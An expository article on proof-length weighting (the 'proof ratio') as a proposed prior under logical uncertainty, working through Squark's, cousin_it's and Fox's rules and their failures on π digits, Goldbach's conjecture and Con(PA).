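# Weighing proofs against refutations by length as a prior for unresolved mathematical claims

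## Proofs, theories and uncertainty about mathematics

Weighing proofs by length is a proposed way of assigning a probability to an unsettled mathematical statement. Each proof of the statement gets a weight, which halves with each extra bit of length. Proofs of the opposite statement are weighted the same way. The proposed probability, called the proof ratio, is the total weight of the statement's proofs divided by the total weight of both sets of proofs. Contributors to online forums on decision theory set out the idea in 2013 and 2014. It belongs to the study of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about questions whose answers already follow from what one accepts.

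Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, illustrates this kind of uncertainty with the 10^100th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. The digit isn't random, because the definition of π fixes it, but people lack the computing power to find it. Yee and Kondo, in *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi*, describe a 2013 calculation that took 94 days and 60 tebibytes of disk space. The 10^100th digit is roughly 10^87 times farther out than the last one they reached, and no plausible improvement in hardware would make it reachable.

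Mathematicians often hold graded beliefs of this sort. Before any testing, a thousand-digit number has about one chance in 2,300 of being prime, because primes near N have a density of about 1/ln N. If its last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9, the chance rises to about one in 920. Mathematicians judge large conjectures in a similar but looser way. In the discussion under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield quoted the topologist John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spaces that has since been proved. Morgan recalled that experts had no shared view of it until William Thurston included it in a much broader conjecture and found evidence for other parts of that conjecture. They then came to believe both, although the new evidence did not bear directly on Poincaré's claim.

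### Theories and what they settle

A theory is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule of logic.

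The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 takes a few lines. If S means "the successor of", then 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. The axiom x + Sy = S(x + y) gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), which equals SS0 by the axiom x + 0 = x. A refutation of a statement is a proof of its negation. The refutation of 1 + 1 = 1 assumes that the statement is true, so that SS0 = S0. Numbers with equal successors are equal, so S0 = 0, which contradicts the axiom that zero is not a successor.

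Checking a proof is mechanical, and so is listing all possible proofs in order of length. A program that does both will eventually reach a proof or a refutation of any statement that PA settles. No general method can give a limit in advance on how long this will take. If one could, a program could decide whether any given statement is provable by searching up to the limit and then stopping, which the work of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 rules out. So a reasoner can accept the axioms, know all the rules, make no mistakes and still be unsure of a statement that the axioms settle.

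A theory is consistent if it proves no statement together with its negation. A statement is independent of a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. The axioms for groups illustrate both. They describe reversible operations, such as adding whole numbers or shuffling cards, and leave open whether the order of two operations matters. Order makes no difference in addition, but it does in shuffling three cards. A model of a theory is a structure that satisfies its axioms. One model is enough to show that a theory is consistent, since no structure makes a statement both true and false. If a statement is true in one model and false in another, it is independent of the theory.

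In classical logic, a contradiction proves every statement, a rule known as explosion. Suppose a theory proves both "1 + 1 = 2" and its negation. From "1 + 1 = 2" it follows that "1 + 1 = 2 or 7 is even", since an "or" needs only one true side. The negation rules out the left side, which leaves "7 is even". The same argument works for any other statement, so an inconsistent theory both proves and refutes everything. People can work in such a theory for a long time without noticing the inconsistency. Gottlob Frege published the first volume of a system for the foundations of arithmetic in 1893, and Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction nine years later.

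### Logical omniscience

Probability theory, the obvious tool for handling uncertainty, fails for mathematical statements. *Bayesianism in Math* (2021), a post on the weblog *Three-Toed Sloth*, gives a compact version of the argument. Probability theory starts from a space of possible worlds and measures how much of that space an event covers. If the events are mathematical statements, the worlds have to be something like models of the axioms. A theorem holds in every model, so its probability is 1, and a refutable statement has probability 0, which leaves the reasoner nothing to learn in either case. An independent statement holds in some models and fails in others, so its probability can lie in between. But proving new theorems never changes that probability, because each theorem already had probability 1, and conditioning on something certain changes nothing.

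The underlying assumption is that the reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Yuan finds the same assumption in coherent probability. A coherent assignment gives every theorem probability 1, and when the theory proves that alternatives are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them holds is the sum of their probabilities. Such an assignment gives equivalent statements the same probability, and given the axioms, every theorem is equivalent to a triviality like 0 = 0.

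An example of Corfield's, from the same discussion, shows what this excludes. Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% confident in it. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the right area for a flat ring. A correct formula must pass this test. Suppose there is a 10% probability that the formula is wrong and passes anyway. By Bayes' theorem, confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. This seems reasonable, but the axioms already settle whether the formula is correct and whether it passes the test, so coherence permits only 0 or 1 where Corfield has 0.5 and 0.1. *Bayesianism in Math* makes the related criticism that Corfield's book on the philosophy of mathematics gives up logical omniscience without saying what should replace standard probability theory.

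Limiting the reasoner to events that are easy to deduce, such as those with short proofs, doesn't help with a hard conjecture that those events leave unsettled. The conjecture would have no probability of its own, only a lower bound from easy statements that imply it and an upper bound from easy statements that it implies. As *Bayesianism in Math* points out, those easy statements still have probability 0 or 1. The bounds are therefore 0 and 1. Weakening the rules so that probabilities need to add up only over finitely many alternatives doesn't help either, because every proof is finite.

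The weblog post takes this as a reason to keep Bayesian probability out of mathematics. Yuan instead requires less than coherence, and turns to logical induction, a method that revises its probabilities as proofs come in. The length-weighted proposals depart from coherence differently, by assigning weight to written proofs, which have measurable lengths, instead of possible worlds.

### Weights that halve with every bit

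The weights assigned to proofs must have a finite sum. If every n-bit string had weight 2^(−n), the 2^n strings of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. A prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, prevents this. For example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free code, and their weights sum to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The strings 0, 1 and 01, whose weights sum to 1¼, are not prefix-free because 01 begins with 0.

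To see why the total never exceeds 1, suppose we toss a fair coin forever and write down the results as bits. The sequence starts with a particular codeword of n bits with probability 2^(−n). It cannot start with two different codewords, since the shorter would then begin the longer, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. The total is less than 1 if there is a positive probability that the sequence starts with no codeword. For example, without 111, the total for the code above is 7/8.

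Any text can be written in a prefix-free code, but the encoding is longer than the text. A crude method is to write each bit twice and finish with 01, so that 101 becomes 11001101. The decoder reads the bits in pairs and stops at the first unequal pair. A text of n bits then takes 2n + 2 bits, a large increase when each bit halves the weight. More efficient codes give the length first and add only about 2 log₂ n bits.

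The proof proposals are modelled on a scheme for predicting data that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It uses a universal computer U, which can run any program, with programs written in a prefix-free code. Weisstein's *Algorithmic Probability* gives the weight of a string x as m_U(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), where the sum runs over all programs p that halt with output x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. This is the chance that a stream of random bits begins with a program that makes U output x. Short programs contribute far more than long ones. A 20-bit program adds about a millionth to the weight, and a 30-bit program about a billionth. Changing the computer changes the weights by at most a constant factor. If a translator of c bits lets U run programs written for another computer V, then m_U(x) is at least 2^(−c) times m_V(x) for every x, though this guarantee is weak when c is large. In the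 mathematical version, proofs replace programs, and the statement that a proof establishes replaces the output.

### Four test cases

Four cases test proof-counting methods in different ways. The simplest is a far digit of π, as in the statement "the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7". An algorithm computes the digit and PA can prove each arithmetical step, so a full transcript of the computation would amount to a proof or a refutation. Nobody can write that transcript, and nobody knows a shortcut. A good method should give the statement a probability of 1/10, or close to it, but no theorem justifies that figure. In 2016 Yuan described it as a wide-open problem whether π is normal, meaning that all digits, and all blocks of digits of a given length, appear equally often in the long run. Even a proof of normality would not determine this particular digit.

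The Riemann hypothesis, a universal claim about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a harder case. Yuan and *Bayesianism in Math* both use it as an example of an open conjecture, but it is no longer open. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, made with Claude, an AI system from the company Anthropic. The proof is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and it had passed the checks of Lean's maintainers by the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute also describes the proof as found and formally verified in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), and expects the work of understanding it to be arduous. Under a weighting by length, a text of that size would have a weight of 2^(−17,000,000) even at a single bit per line.

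Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, can serve as the example instead. It states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 20 is 7 + 13. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10^18. In September 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 described an AI proof of a weaker version in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). In that version, the two numbers need not be prime as long as each has an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The original remained unproved, and *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) still treated it as a conjecture on 4 December.

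Goldbach's conjecture is especially useful because of its logical form. If it is false, some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, and PA can refute the conjecture by checking all the candidate pairs for that number. If it is true, PA may or may not have a proof. So if the conjecture is independent of PA, it is true. Checking more even numbers can prove that each of them is the sum of two primes, but it can never prove the general claim.

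If PA is sound, it certainly leaves open Con(PA), the claim that PA is consistent. When every possible proof is given a code number, Con(PA) becomes a statement about numbers, namely that no number is the code of a PA proof of 0 = 1. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory of this kind does not prove its own consistency. PA does not refute Con(PA) either, provided that its theorems are true of the ordinary whole numbers, as nearly all mathematicians believe. Coherent probabilities can therefore leave Con(PA) uncertain, unlike in the case of the digit. PA has models in which Con(PA) is false, and, as Yuan notes, a reasoner who comes to accept Con(PA) discards them. A method that considers only proofs within PA provides no evidence for or against Con(PA).

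The remaining case is a theory instead of a statement. It consists of PA and the false axiom "the 12,100,000,000,000th decimal digit of π is 6". Yee and Kondo's listing has a 5 in that place. Since PA proves that the digit is 5, the enlarged theory is inconsistent, and by explosion it proves every statement and its negation. But a contradiction may be very hard to reach. Any proof of a contradiction in the enlarged theory can be converted, with modest extra length, into a PA refutation of the added axiom, and the known way to get such a refutation is to compute the digit. A transcript of Yee and Kondo's calculation would contain more than 12 trillion digits in its output alone. Someone who adopted the axiom without repeating the calculation could prove ordinary facts of arithmetic for a lifetime without meeting a contradiction.

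## How proofs are weighed against refutations

The first version of the proposal was meant for theories that may contain a hidden contradiction. In September 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, held a workshop that considered, among other things, a decision problem that depends on a digit of π the decision-maker has not computed. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (cousin_it, 2013) describes the resulting ideas, most of which came from cousin_it and the computer scientist Paul Christiano. *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, a later post on the same problem, identifies cousin_it as Vladimir Slepnev. The participants wanted probabilities that would still make sense in a theory such as PA plus "the billionth digit of π is even", even if that digit turns out to be odd and the theory is therefore inconsistent.

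### Dividing by the total

The simplest idea is to give a statement a probability P(L) that falls as the length L of its proof grows. cousin_it rejected this because in a complicated problem every relevant statement may have a long proof, and then every one of them gets a probability near zero. The remedy was to take a set of statements that the reasoner regards as mutually exclusive, with proof lengths L1, L2 and so on, and to divide each value by the total. The first statement then gets the probability

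P(L1) / (P(L1) + P(L2) + …).

Suppose three alternatives have proofs of 1,000,000, 1,000,001 and 1,000,003 bits, and P halves with each additional bit. The first weight is twice the second and eight times the third, so the probabilities are 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. The first million bits of length reduce all three weights by the same factor, which cancels out.

The formula leaves the choice of P open, and that choice makes a large difference when there are few alternatives. Manfred (2014), in *Thought experiments on simplicity in logical probability*, asked why a preference for simple statements should be exponential rather than, say, a power law. Richard Kennaway answered in the comments that there are exponentially many complicated hypotheses, so on average their probabilities have to fall at least exponentially. Manfred replied, correctly for the formula above, that this need not matter when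 only three answers are possible. Take two alternatives with proofs of 10 and 13 bits. Halving the weight with each extra bit gives the first a probability of 8/9, or 89%, while a weight of 1/L² gives it 169/269, or 63%. The formula gives no reason to choose one weighting over the other. Kennaway's point does apply if every proof of a statement counts, rather than just one. Anyone can lengthen a proof by inserting irrelevant lines, and the number of ways to do so grows exponentially with the length added, so under a weight of 1/L² the total would be infinite.

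The formula resembled Bayes' theorem, so cousin_it looked for a random event that would make it an actual application of the theorem. cousin_it's solution was to generate random proofs in PA, with a probability that depends on their length, and discard the invalid ones. The probability of an alternative is then the chance that a random valid proof proves it, given that the proof proves one of the alternatives on the list. This changes the formula slightly, because a random draw can produce any proof of a statement, while the formula uses a single proof length for each statement. Having several short proofs therefore raises a statement's probability under the random draw.

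In a comment on Manfred's post, cousin_it restated the rule for any list of statements S_1 to S_n and added that the values always sum to 1 if at least one of the statements is true. Strictly, at least one has to be provable. Either Con(PA) or its negation is true, but PA proves neither if it is sound, so there are no valid proofs to weigh and the rule yields 0/0. The error doesn't matter in the original setting, where the statements describe the output of a program that halts, because PA proves every true statement of that kind.

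The alternatives on the list also need not contradict each other. In the notes, they are conditionals such as "if the program returned 1, the payoff would be 5" and "if the program returned 1, the payoff would be 10". When the program returns something other than 1, a consistent theory can prove both, because a false premise implies anything.

### The proof ratio

The version that weighs proofs of a statement against proofs of its negation appears in *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, posted in March 2014 by Squark, another forum contributor. Squark credited the method to cousin_it and used it as the first step towards a system that could trust its own proofs.

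In an inconsistent theory, every statement has a proof and so does its negation (the principle of explosion), so a reasoner learns nothing from the fact that a statement has a proof. Squark proposed weighing the proofs of a statement against the proofs of its negation, as a court weighs arguments for both sides, and giving shorter proofs more weight, as Solomonoff's method does with shorter programs. In the comments, Squark also suspected that human brains do something similar, since arguments for and against seem to come more naturally to people than proofs do.

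The comparison with a court is imperfect because a court can dismiss an argument as bad, whereas every proof in an inconsistent theory follows the rules. Length therefore has to serve as a proxy for quality. There is some reason to expect this to work. If an axiom giving a wrong digit of π is added to PA, the short proof of 1 + 1 = 2 does not use the false axiom, while the known refutation includes the whole calculation of the digit. But a long proof is not always suspicious, since true statements can have long proofs too.

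To state the rule exactly, fix a theory and a prefix-free code for its proofs, and let each coded proof count as a proof of its last line only. The proof weight of a statement φ is

w(φ) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all coded proofs p of φ and |p| is the length of p in bits. As with Solomonoff's programs, this is the chance that a random bit sequence begins with a proof of φ. Squark's formula divides the chance that a random bit sequence proves the statement by the chance that it proves either the statement or its negation. In terms of weights, this is the proof ratio:

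w(φ) / (w(φ) + w(¬φ)).

Suppose φ has two proofs, of 10 and 12 bits, and one refutation, of 13 bits. (A real theory would also have infinitely many longer proofs and refutations, which this example ignores.) The proofs weigh 1/1,024 + 1/4,096, or 10/8,192, and the refutation weighs 1/8,192. The ratio of proof weight to total weight is 10/11, or about 91%. Out of every 8,192 random bit sequences, about ten begin with a proof of φ and one begins with a refutation, and the ratio excludes the rest. If only the shortest proof and the refutation counted, the ratio would be 8/9, so the 12-bit proof adds about two percentage points.

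Real formal proofs are far longer than this, but only the differences in length affect the result. Adding a thousand bits to each of the three texts would leave the ratio at 10/11. Even small differences have a large effect. If φ has one proof and one refutation, and the refutation is 20 bits longer (less than three characters of ordinary computer text), the odds in favour of φ are about a million to one.

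The theory in this example is inconsistent, since it proves both φ and ¬φ. In a consistent theory, at least one of the two weights is zero, so the ratio is either 0 or 1 when one side has a proof. If neither side has a proof, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no probability.

A smaller problem is that the probabilities of φ and ¬φ should sum to 1 but may not. The formula for ¬φ compares proofs of ¬φ with proofs of ¬¬φ, which usually differ in length from proofs of φ. The simplest fix is to treat φ and ¬¬φ as the same statement. In the comments on the post, Squark mentioned treating sentences as equivalent when elementary logic makes them so, which would cover this case.

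Calculating the ratio is possible in principle. cousin_it noted that a finite number of sampled proofs is enough for any desired precision. To see why, suppose the weights of all the codewords add up to exactly 1, and someone has gone through part of the list. The proofs of φ found so far weigh a, the refutations weigh b, and the codewords not yet examined weigh r. At worst all of the unexamined weight belongs to refutations, and at best all of it belongs to proofs. So the ratio lies between

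a / (a + b + r) and (a + r) / (a + b + r).

As the search continues, r shrinks towards zero, and the two bounds converge to the ratio if the search finds at least one proof or refutation.

Even loose bounds take an enormous amount of computation, though. In the example, a + b is 11/8,192. If r is also 11/8,192, the bounds are 10/22 and 21/22, or about 45% and 95%. With a code that adds about 2 log₂ n bits to an n-bit text, the n-bit texts have a total weight of roughly 1/n², and the texts longer than N bits have a total weight of roughly 1/N. Getting r down to 11/8,192 therefore means examining every text of up to about 745 bits, which is more than 10^224 texts. Squark accepted a similar tradeoff in the extended system built on this ratio. Cutting off the evidence at a maximum length makes the probabilities computable, but the time needed grows exponentially with that maximum.

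### Failed attempts at proof

A second argument for the approach is based on how people revise their confidence. cousin_it described someone who is unsure of a statement but thinks a certain method will probably prove it. When they check a couple of obvious proofs and these don't work, they lower their probability. This resembles Bayesian updating on observed proofs, and cousin_it thought it was similar to drawing random proofs and seeing what they prove.

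It is reasonable to lose some confidence in a conjecture when a search for a short proof fails. Suppose a mathematician is 50% confident in a conjecture and thinks there is a 20% chance that it has a proof short enough to find in a month. Only a true conjecture has a proof, so the 50% consists of 20% for "true, with a short proof" and 30% for "true, without one". If a thorough month of searching finds nothing, the first possibility is ruled out, and confidence should drop to 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%.

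The proof ratio doesn't reproduce this calculation. It is a fixed number that depends on all the proofs and refutations in the theory, including those nobody has found. A search can improve an estimate of it only by finding a proof or refutation, because the formula conditions on having proved φ or ¬φ and so excludes random texts that prove neither. In the bounds above, if a and b are both zero, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1, however small r has become. The mathematician reached 37.5% from an opinion about what the unread texts were likely to contain, and neither the notes nor Squark's formula provides one.

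The same difficulty arises with refutations. Computers have searched at length for a refutation of Goldbach's conjecture and found none. Many people would count this in the conjecture's favour, but the bounds on its probability remain 0 and 1.

*Naturalistic Logical Updates* contains a later attempt to deal with failed searches. Its author didn't think the prior from the 2013 workshop had the right properties, and built a different one by drawing random sentences and keeping those that fit with the sentences already accepted. The author also wanted a long, failed attempt at a proof to make a statement less likely. This requires the probability before a search to equal the average of the probabilities after success and after failure, weighted by the chance of each outcome. The mathematician above meets this requirement, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. The requirement is too weak on its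 own, because it also holds if neither outcome changes the probability. The reasoner must also believe that any statement with a proof of at most a given length is true. The author suggested building this belief into the prior but did not show that the result would still be well defined and computable, and listed the problem among the post's limitations.

### A rule based on the shortest proof

Benjamin Fox proposed a simpler rule in *An Attempt at Logical Uncertainty*, a 2014 forum post. Fox also took Solomonoff's method as the model, but the rule uses only the shortest proof and does not weigh it against anything. If the shortest proof of a true statement φ has length L, then

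P(φ) = 1/2 + 2^(−L).

A false statement gets 1 minus the probability of its negation. Fox measured length in steps rather than bits so that an axiom, which needs no earlier lines, has a proof of length 1. Fox chose the formula so that axioms would have probability 1, harder theorems would have lower probabilities than easier ones, and independent statements would have probability 1/2. For independent statements, Fox set the length L to infinity, which makes the formula's second term zero.

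Fox was more pleased with the method of updating. After proving a statement, the reasoner adds it to the axioms and recalculates everything. Suppose the shortest proof of φ has ten lines, where the first six prove a lemma and the last four need nothing else from those six. Once the lemma is an axiom, one line replaces the first six, and the proof has five lines. The probability of φ rises from about 50.1% to 53.1%. It reaches 100% only when the reasoner proves φ itself and adds it to the axioms. Partial progress towards a proof can therefore raise a statement's probability, whereas the proof ratio has no comparable way to reflect such progress in a consistent theory.

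The numbers are hard to accept as probabilities, however. A theorem with a 20-line proof gets 50.0001%. Each of the ten statements "the 10^100th digit of π is d", for d from 0 to 9, gets almost exactly 1/2, because its proof or refutation by direct computation is so long. Exactly one of the ten is true, so their probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to about 5.

Commenters found the same fault in how the rule treats independent statements. One gave the example of three independent statements that the theory proves to be mutually exclusive. The rule gives each a probability of 1/2, so the probability that one of them holds would have to be 3/2. Fox conceded the point and agreed to call the rule a "probability assignment" rather than a probability measure. Fox still maintained that the important question was how to treat statements that are provable but not yet proved.

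The rule has a different defect for those statements. It gives every theorem a probability above 1/2 and every refutable statement a probability below 1/2, so anyone who knew the exact probability of a settled statement would also know whether it was true. A commenter made the converse point that calculating the probability requires finding a proof, and by then one may as well give the statement probability 1.

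The most instructive objection is that Fox's rule can make "φ or ψ" less probable than φ, which is impossible because "φ or ψ" is true whenever φ is. Suppose φ has a short proof that doesn't mention ψ, and ψ has no short proof of its own. The shortest proof of "φ or ψ" may then be the proof of φ with one more line at the end, and that line halves the second term of Fox's formula. For example, the axiom x + 0 = x has probability 1. The statement "x + 0 = x, or 7 is even" is not an axiom but follows from that one in a single step, so its proof has two lines and its probability is only 3/4.

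This seems to conflict with cousin_it's remark under Manfred's post. Manfred had asked whether simple statements are more likely to be true than complex ones. According to cousin_it, complexity itself is irrelevant, because a statement that joins many claims with "and" should have a low probability and one that joins them with "or" should have a high one. Weighting by proof length was supposed to agree with this, because proofs of "or" statements tend to be shorter. They often are, since a proof of "φ or ψ" can go through φ, through ψ or through neither. For example, "Goldbach's conjecture is true or it is false" has a proof of a few lines, although nobody has proved either half. But the laws of probability must hold in every case, and the one extra line is enough to violate them.

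The proof ratio avoids the problem in a consistent theory. If φ is provable, so is "φ or ψ". Neither has a refutation, so both get probability 1 regardless of proof length. In an inconsistent theory the problem can return, depending on how long the refutations are. Suppose φ has a 10-bit proof and a 13-bit refutation, for a ratio of 8/9, and the extra line needed to derive "φ or ψ" from φ brings its proof to 14 bits. Refuting "φ or ψ" requires refuting both φ and ψ. If that takes 20 bits, the ratio rises to 64/65, as it should. If it takes only 16 bits, the ratio falls to 4/5, making "φ or ψ" less probable than φ.

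## The result in a consistent theory

As far as anyone knows, nearly all the theories that mathematicians use are consistent, and in a consistent theory the proof ratio can only be 1, 0 or undefined. A theorem φ whose shortest proof has L bits has a proof weight w(φ) of at least 2^(−L) and no refutations, so its ratio is w(φ) / (w(φ) + 0), which is 1. A refutable statement has no proofs, so its ratio is 0. An independent statement has neither proofs nor refutations, so its ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

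Weighting by length is the distinctive feature of the proposal, but it has no effect in a consistent theory because the lengths cancel out. A theorem gets exactly 1 whether its shortest proof is 50 bits long or would fill a library. The result would be the same if the weights fell by a factor of ten with each bit, or followed any other rule that gives every proof a positive weight and keeps the total finite.

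At first Squark counted the 1s and 0s in the method's favour, since coherent probabilities have them too. In a follow-up posted on 28 March 2014, *Logical thermodynamics*, Squark conceded that the system expressed no uncertainty about "the zillionth digit of pi". (That system extends the ratio, and for a statement with no evidence on either side it gives the whole interval from 0 to 1.)

### Searching up to a fixed length

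A real search has to stop at some length, say D bits. If only proofs and refutations of up to D bits count, and the shortest proof of φ has L bits, the ratio is 0/0 while D is less than L and 1 from then on. It doesn't rise gradually as D approaches L. For example, counting only publicly known proofs, the ratio for the Riemann hypothesis was still 0/0 on 19 November 2026, after more than a century and a half of work, and became 1 after the announcement on the 20th.

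The jump to 1 also depends on trusting that the theory is consistent. Suppose the search finds its first proof at 1,000 bits. That proof weighs 2^(−1,000), while the longer texts, which the search has not checked, weigh about 1/1,000 in total. If all of those could be refutations, we can conclude only that the full ratio is above roughly 10^(−298).

The limited ratio has no value for exactly the unresolved claims, those that nobody has proved or refuted. Mathematicians need some estimate for these claims. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) points out that someone constructing a proof constantly has to choose which claim to try to establish next, and that a sense of which claims are likely to be true guides that choice.

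### A digit, a conjecture and a consistency claim

PA proves one of the ten statements "the 10^100th digit of π is d" and refutes the other nine. With no limit on length, the ratio is 1 for the true statement and 0 for each of the others, so the ratios sum to 1 as they should. But the only known way to prove or refute these statements is to write out an impossibly long computation, and for any feasible D all ten ratios are 0/0. No choice of D gives 1/10, the value Yuan and most other people would choose.

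For Goldbach's conjecture, the full ratio is 0 if some even number is an exception, 1 if PA proves the conjecture, and 0/0, which is undefined, if the conjecture is true but PA has no proof of it. If the conjecture is independent of PA, it must be true, so anyone who learned that the ratio was undefined would know that the conjecture was true. The ratio isn't 0.95 in any of the three cases, so it can't represent the confidence of a mathematician who is 95% sure of the conjecture.

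If PA is sound, Con(PA) has no ratio in PA at any length. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics, proves Con(PA), so the ratio there is 1 if that theory is consistent. Adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA as an axiom gives a theory in which Con(PA) has a ratio of 0. By Gödel's theorem, this theory is consistent if PA is. A true statement can therefore have a ratio of 0 even in a consistent theory, because the ratio depends on what the axioms prove, and an axiom may be false.

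### A default of one half

One could simply fill the gap with a fixed number. Fox gave independent statements a probability of 1/2, on the grounds that either φ or ¬φ is true and the theory offers no reason to prefer one of them. The objection that Fox conceded, about three independent and mutually exclusive statements, has a concrete example in PA:

- PA is inconsistent.
- PA is consistent, but PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom is not.
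- PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom is consistent.

Exactly one of these is true, and PA can prove this. If PA is sound, Gödel's theorem implies that PA settles none of them. Fox's rule gives each a probability of 1/2, so the probabilities add up to 3/2 instead of 1. The appeal to symmetry fails because the negation of each statement amounts to "one of the other two is true", so treating all three statements equally rules out treating a statement and its negation equally.

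Fox's rule is also impossible to apply as written. A search can confirm that a statement has a proof, but no general method can confirm that it has neither a proof nor a refutation. A workable version would search through all possible proofs, give proved statements 1 and disproved ones 0, and give 1/2 to everything not yet settled. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, an unfinished explanatory article, describes this procedure as an example of a trivial algorithm.

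That default leaves out much of what mathematicians know. For example, the algorithm gives a probability of 1/2 to the claim that no two primes add up to a particular untested hundred-digit even number. The density of primes suggests that around 10^95 pairs do.

Dividing the probability equally among the alternatives works better for the digit of π, where it gives 1/10, but the result depends on the choice of alternatives. If they are "7" and "not 7", the probability of 7 is 1/2. Priors based on coherent probability can give independent statements intermediate values that do add up, but they don't get those values by comparing proofs with refutations.

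### The chance that someone will find a proof

Another option is to estimate how likely a proof is to turn up. This estimate can't come from the ratio, so it requires a separate prior over proofs nobody has seen. The record of past attempts is one possible source for that prior.

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, sampled 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and had OpenAI's GPT models try to settle them. The models worked in up to three passes, with each later pass covering only the conjectures still open. They proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, and 84% of these passed a review by another instance of the same model.

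| Pass | Conjectures attempted | Proofs proposed | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 33 | 49 | 40% |
| 2 | 118 | 11 | 15 | 42% |
| 3 | 92 | 11 | 6 | 65% |

On these figures, a conjecture that reached the third pass had a 12% chance of getting a proof there and a 7% chance of getting a counterexample. Even if every proposed answer is right, the proportion of true conjectures among the 92 could be anywhere from 12% to 93%, because the 75 that stayed open could all be false or all be true. The split between proofs and counterexamples changed considerably between passes, which makes it risky to narrow this range by assuming that the open conjectures split the same way as the answered ones. The third pass also used a stronger model, so it's unclear whether the harder conjectures are more often true or the stronger model is better at proofs.

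Some of the counterexamples seem to work only because a condition was accidentally left out of the conjecture. One was the trivial group, which has a single element. Jenne and colleagues suspect that the intended conjecture survives in such cases.

One statement can also be less likely to be true than another but more likely to be proved. As a rough guess, there is a 1/3 probability that the number of prime factors of a certain 22-digit number is divisible by 3, and a 1/2 probability that a certain 200-digit number has an even number of prime factors. A computer can settle the first claim in moments, but probably nobody will ever bother to factor that particular 200-digit number, so the first claim is more likely to be proved.

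The same thing can happen with claims of real mathematical interest. Some problems have programs that solve them quickly on average, and never give a wrong answer, by flipping coins. Complexity theorists call this class of problems ZPP. Consider two claims, each of which says that programs could solve these problems quickly without coins if they could get instant answers to some other type of question:

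- In one claim, the question is whether two networks have the same structure, a problem known as graph isomorphism.
- In the other, it is whether A(n) + 1 has an even or odd number of distinct prime factors, where A is the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast.

Both claims are true if coin flips never really help. Even if they do help, we have good reason to believe the claim about A(n), because those answers should look random and could replace the coins. But proving this looks hopeless. We have no comparable reason to believe the claim about networks, although graph isomorphism has a large body of theory and many people working on it. The claim about networks could therefore be more likely to have a proof by 2050, even though the claim about A(n) is more likely to be true.

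Con(PA) is the extreme case. Nearly all mathematicians believe it, but if they are right, the chance that anyone will find a proof of it in PA is zero.

### Proofs that may contain mistakes

A valid proof settles the question. But human derivations contain mistakes, so if we count apparent proofs as well as valid ones, a statement can have arguments both for and against it even in a consistent theory. The ratio can then fall between 0 and 1, though it remains 0/0 for a statement with no apparent proof or refutation.

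Length also matters again if proofs can contain errors. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, note that if each step has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. With an error rate of ε per step, the probability that all n steps are correct is (1 − ε)^n. This probability falls exponentially with length, as the weights in the proof ratio do. At an error rate of one in a thousand, it takes almost 700 steps to halve, whereas the weights in the proof ratio halve with every additional bit.

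Fox's formula turns out to be a special case. Suppose that a proof containing an error leaves its conclusion with a probability of 1/2. The probability of the conclusion is then

1/2 + (1 − ε)^n / 2.

For a proof of L lines in which the first line is certain and every later line is wrong half the time, this becomes 1/2 + 2^(−L), which is Fox's rule. So Fox's numbers would suit an extremely careless reasoner. With an error rate of one in a thousand per line, a theorem with a 20-line proof has a probability of about 99%, compared with 50.0001% under Fox's rule. If a computer has checked the proof, the error rate per line is practically zero. The remaining doubts, such as whether the formal statement means what its author intended, don't grow with the number of lines.

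Several independent arguments can make up for unreliable steps. Viteri and DeDeo compare a conclusion that depends on a single chain of 2k steps with one that can rest on either of two independent arguments of k steps each. If each step has error rate ε, the single chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^(2k), while both shorter arguments fail with probability (1 − (1 − ε)^k)². With k = 100 and ε = 0.001, these probabilities are 18% and 0.9%.

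Real proofs contain many such overlapping paths. Viteri and DeDeo extracted the network of claims from each of 48 proofs written in Coq, a proof-checking system, and modelled belief as spreading both from premises to conclusions and back. One network had 12,407 claims from the proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. At an error rate of 1% per step, a single chain of that length would have a probability of about 10^(−54) of containing no errors. In the model, belief in the theorem reached 98.9%. The model describes how people become convinced, and it can produce the same near-certainty about a falsehood.

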